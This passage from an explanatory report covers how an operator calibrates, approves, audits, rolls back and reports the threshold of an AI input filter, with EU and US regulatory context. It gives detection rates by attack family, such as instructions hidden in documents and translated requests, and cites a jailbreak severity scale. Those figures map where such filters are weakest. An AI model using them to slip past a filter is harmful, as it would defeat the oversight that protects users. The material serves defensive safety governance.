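| | Instructions in documents: 130 of 200, or 65% (58% to 71%) | Auditors |
| | Translated requests: 52 of 100, or 52% (42% to 62%) | Auditors |
| Transfer tests, same τ | Coding: 12 of 500 benign requests blocked, or 2.4% (1.4% to 4.1%) | Public |
| | Languages other than English: 31 of 500, or 6.2% (4.4% to 8.7%) | Public |
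| Last change | 16 November 2026, τ reset after a model update | Public |
| Valid until | 16 February 2027, or the next change to the model, filter or prompt format | Public |

The audit gives a narrower range than calibration because it measures this particular threshold on ten times as many requests. At the audited rate, the service blocks about 9,300 to 13,400 benign requests a day. The detection intervals treat τ as fixed, which is correct here because they describe the filter in use.

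According to the transfer tests, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day in a language other than English has about a 72% chance of having at least one blocked, compared with about 20% for an average user. The service could accurately publish only the overall rate of 1.12%, but these users would then have no way of knowing that the filter works so much worse for them.

The overall detection rate depends on the mix of test attacks. If half the real attacks were translated requests and half were instructions in documents, detection would be 58.5% and the service would miss about 415 attacks a day instead of 200. A customer whose AI agent reads documents needs to know the 65% detection rate for instructions in documents. If publishing that rate would be unwise, the service could give it to such customers under a confidentiality agreement.

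### Who approves a change

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on the internal safeguards report, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for launch. Thresholds can move many times between launches, and requiring that process for every weekly reset would discourage needed maintenance. A sensible division would depend on the type of change:

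| Change | Evidence needed | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reset τ to the same target | Fresh sample of at least 10,000 benign requests and a test on labelled attacks | Filter team, with an entry in the log |
| Choose a new target | Expected daily false blocks and missed attacks at both targets | Heads of safety and product together |
| Replace the filter or the model it reads | Both error rates on the same requests before and after, including weak groups and attack families | Heads of safety and product together |
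| Block more in an emergency | A confirmed serious bypass | Safety lead on duty, for 14 days at most |

One person from the safety team and one from the product team should approve any new target, because the safety team is responsible for missed attacks and the product team hears from blocked customers. Neither should be able to change the threshold alone, except in an emergency.

An emergency change lasts 14 days, after which the old threshold returns unless both heads approve the new one. Without this limit, the false-block rate would tend to rise after each incident if blocking more were quick and blocking less required a long review. Four emergency changes that each raised the rate by half would take it from 1% to about 5%.

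### The evidence for a move

Changing τ alone changes the filter's decision only for requests that score between the old and new cutoffs. In the example service, lowering τ from 2.33 to 2.12 would block about 7,100 more benign requests a day and stop about 54 more attacks, or about 130 false blocks for each extra attack stopped. The approvers must then decide whether a missed attack is worse than 130 false blocks, which is a clearer question than whether 2.12 is a good threshold.

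Reading the affected requests is a good way to find out who a threshold change would harm. The team would learn little about the benefit this way, because fewer than one in 100 of those requests would be an attack, so it also needs labelled attacks.

When the filter itself changes, the team needs both versions' error rates on the same requests. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on its new biology rules. Experts can judge whether the rules make sense, but the team still has to run a test to measure the error rates.

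### What should trigger a review

An audit should trigger a review if its count of false blocks falls outside the limits, which are 80 and 121 for 10,000 requests at a 1% target. A new version of a protected model should also trigger a review if the filter reads that model's activations. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, so every release that uses them involves new thresholds. Changes to the system prompt, the supported languages or the definition of a prohibited request are easier to overlook.

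A new jailbreak should trigger a review if it is serious enough. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale with levels from zero to four, based on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily attackers can find it. An operator could require an immediate review for levels three and four and handle the rest in the next scheduled review.

The same scale also gives a reason to relax a filter. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that reveals the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in 2021, when the flaw was unknown. The jailbreak scores zero today because ordinary scanners find the flaw. An operator who reviews thresholds only after attacks will miss such changes and keep blocking requests that no longer pose much risk.

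### Rolling back and hearing appeals

A rollback has to restore τ together with the filter version and, for an activation probe, the model version. Restoring the old τ while keeping the new model could produce an operating point that nobody has tested. If the operator cannot restore the old model, they can either recalibrate immediately or use a separate filter that reads only text.

Releasing a change to 5% of traffic first would quickly reveal a large rise in false blocks. In the example service, that 5% contains about 49,950 benign requests a day. At a 1% false-block rate, the filter would block about 500 of them, with a standard deviation of 22. At 1.5%, it would block about 750, which is far outside ordinary variation. The trial would not reveal a rise in missed attacks, because the 5% contains only about 50 attacks and those that pass look like ordinary requests. The operator therefore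 needs to test the filter against attacks before any release that makes it block less.

Appeals can correct mistakes that a rollback would not. OpenAI tells customers to contact support to regain access before a seven-day restriction ends. It also describes human review and warnings before an individual user loses access. Users had no chance to appeal Anthropic's original limits on AI-development requests because those limits were hidden.

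If 5% of wrongly blocked users in the example appeal, reviewers receive about 500 appeals a day, which take 25 hours to review at three minutes each. A successful appeal should usually restore the person's access or create an exception for their kind of work. Moving τ instead would affect every user because of the few who appealed. The operator could publish how many appeals succeed and how long they take, as long as readers don't mistake the success rate for the false-block rate.

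### What EU law and US guidance require

The EU's AI Act regulates filters mainly when they are part of a high-risk AI system. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout such a system's life and to test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined in advance. Those thresholds are standards for passing a test, such as a maximum miss rate, and differ from τ. Article 15 requires the system to have appropriate and consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must declare its accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

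Neither article explicitly requires a provider to report a confidence interval or publish τ. But an accuracy figure with no interval is weak evidence of consistent performance, so a provider could use the one-page report as evidence of compliance. Article 15 also addresses poisoned training data and feedback loops in systems that keep learning, and those provisions could support controls on who can add examples to a calibration set.

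These two articles don't cover an ordinary chatbot because general conversation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. That list includes hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and the Act also treats safety components of some regulated products as high-risk. If a company uses a chatbot to screen job applicants, the chatbot's filter is part of a high-risk system, and wrongly blocking applicants becomes one of the risks to be managed.

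The Act as adopted in 2024 applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A provider needs to check the amended text for its kind of system, but a delay does not bring an ordinary chatbot into scope.

EU duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", and lists filtering inputs and outputs among possible safeguards. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model. They must also allow for uncertainty about how well their safeguards work when deciding whether a risk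 is acceptable, which gives them a reason to include intervals for important filters in the report. They may remove details from published summaries if disclosure would weaken a safeguard. A small company that adds its own filter to someone else's model would normally have no such duties.

The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law that has applied in full since 17 February 2024, comes closest to requiring a public error rate. Article 15 requires providers of intermediary services, such as hosting companies and social networks, to report on their content moderation at least once a year, including indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of automated tools. Small and micro companies are generally exempt.

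The article does not define that rate or require an interval. If the example filter moderated posts on a social network, its operator could report for the same day that the filter blocked 1% of harmless posts, that 1.02% of all its decisions were wrong, or that 92.6% of its blocks were wrong. A useful report would give the counts behind the rate so that readers could calculate the other two.

A chatbot's filter may also fall outside this law. The law defines content moderation in terms of material that users provide, but the chatbot's provider generates the answers. Users' prompts fit the definition better, but the service must also qualify as an intermediary, and it is unclear whether a service for private conversations with a model does. If the chatbot includes a search engine or public sharing, its provider may have duties for those features. When the law applies to an online platform,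 the platform must also offer users a free internal complaints process, and it cannot decide complaints using automated tools alone.

The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fits threshold reporting better than either EU law. It calls for performance assessments with measures of uncertainty and formal documentation of the results. It also recommends plans for monitoring after deployment that cover appeals, incident response, recovery and change management. The framework applies to all AI systems, including an ordinary chatbot's filter, but it sets no maximum error rate and is voluntary unless a contract or another law makes it binding.
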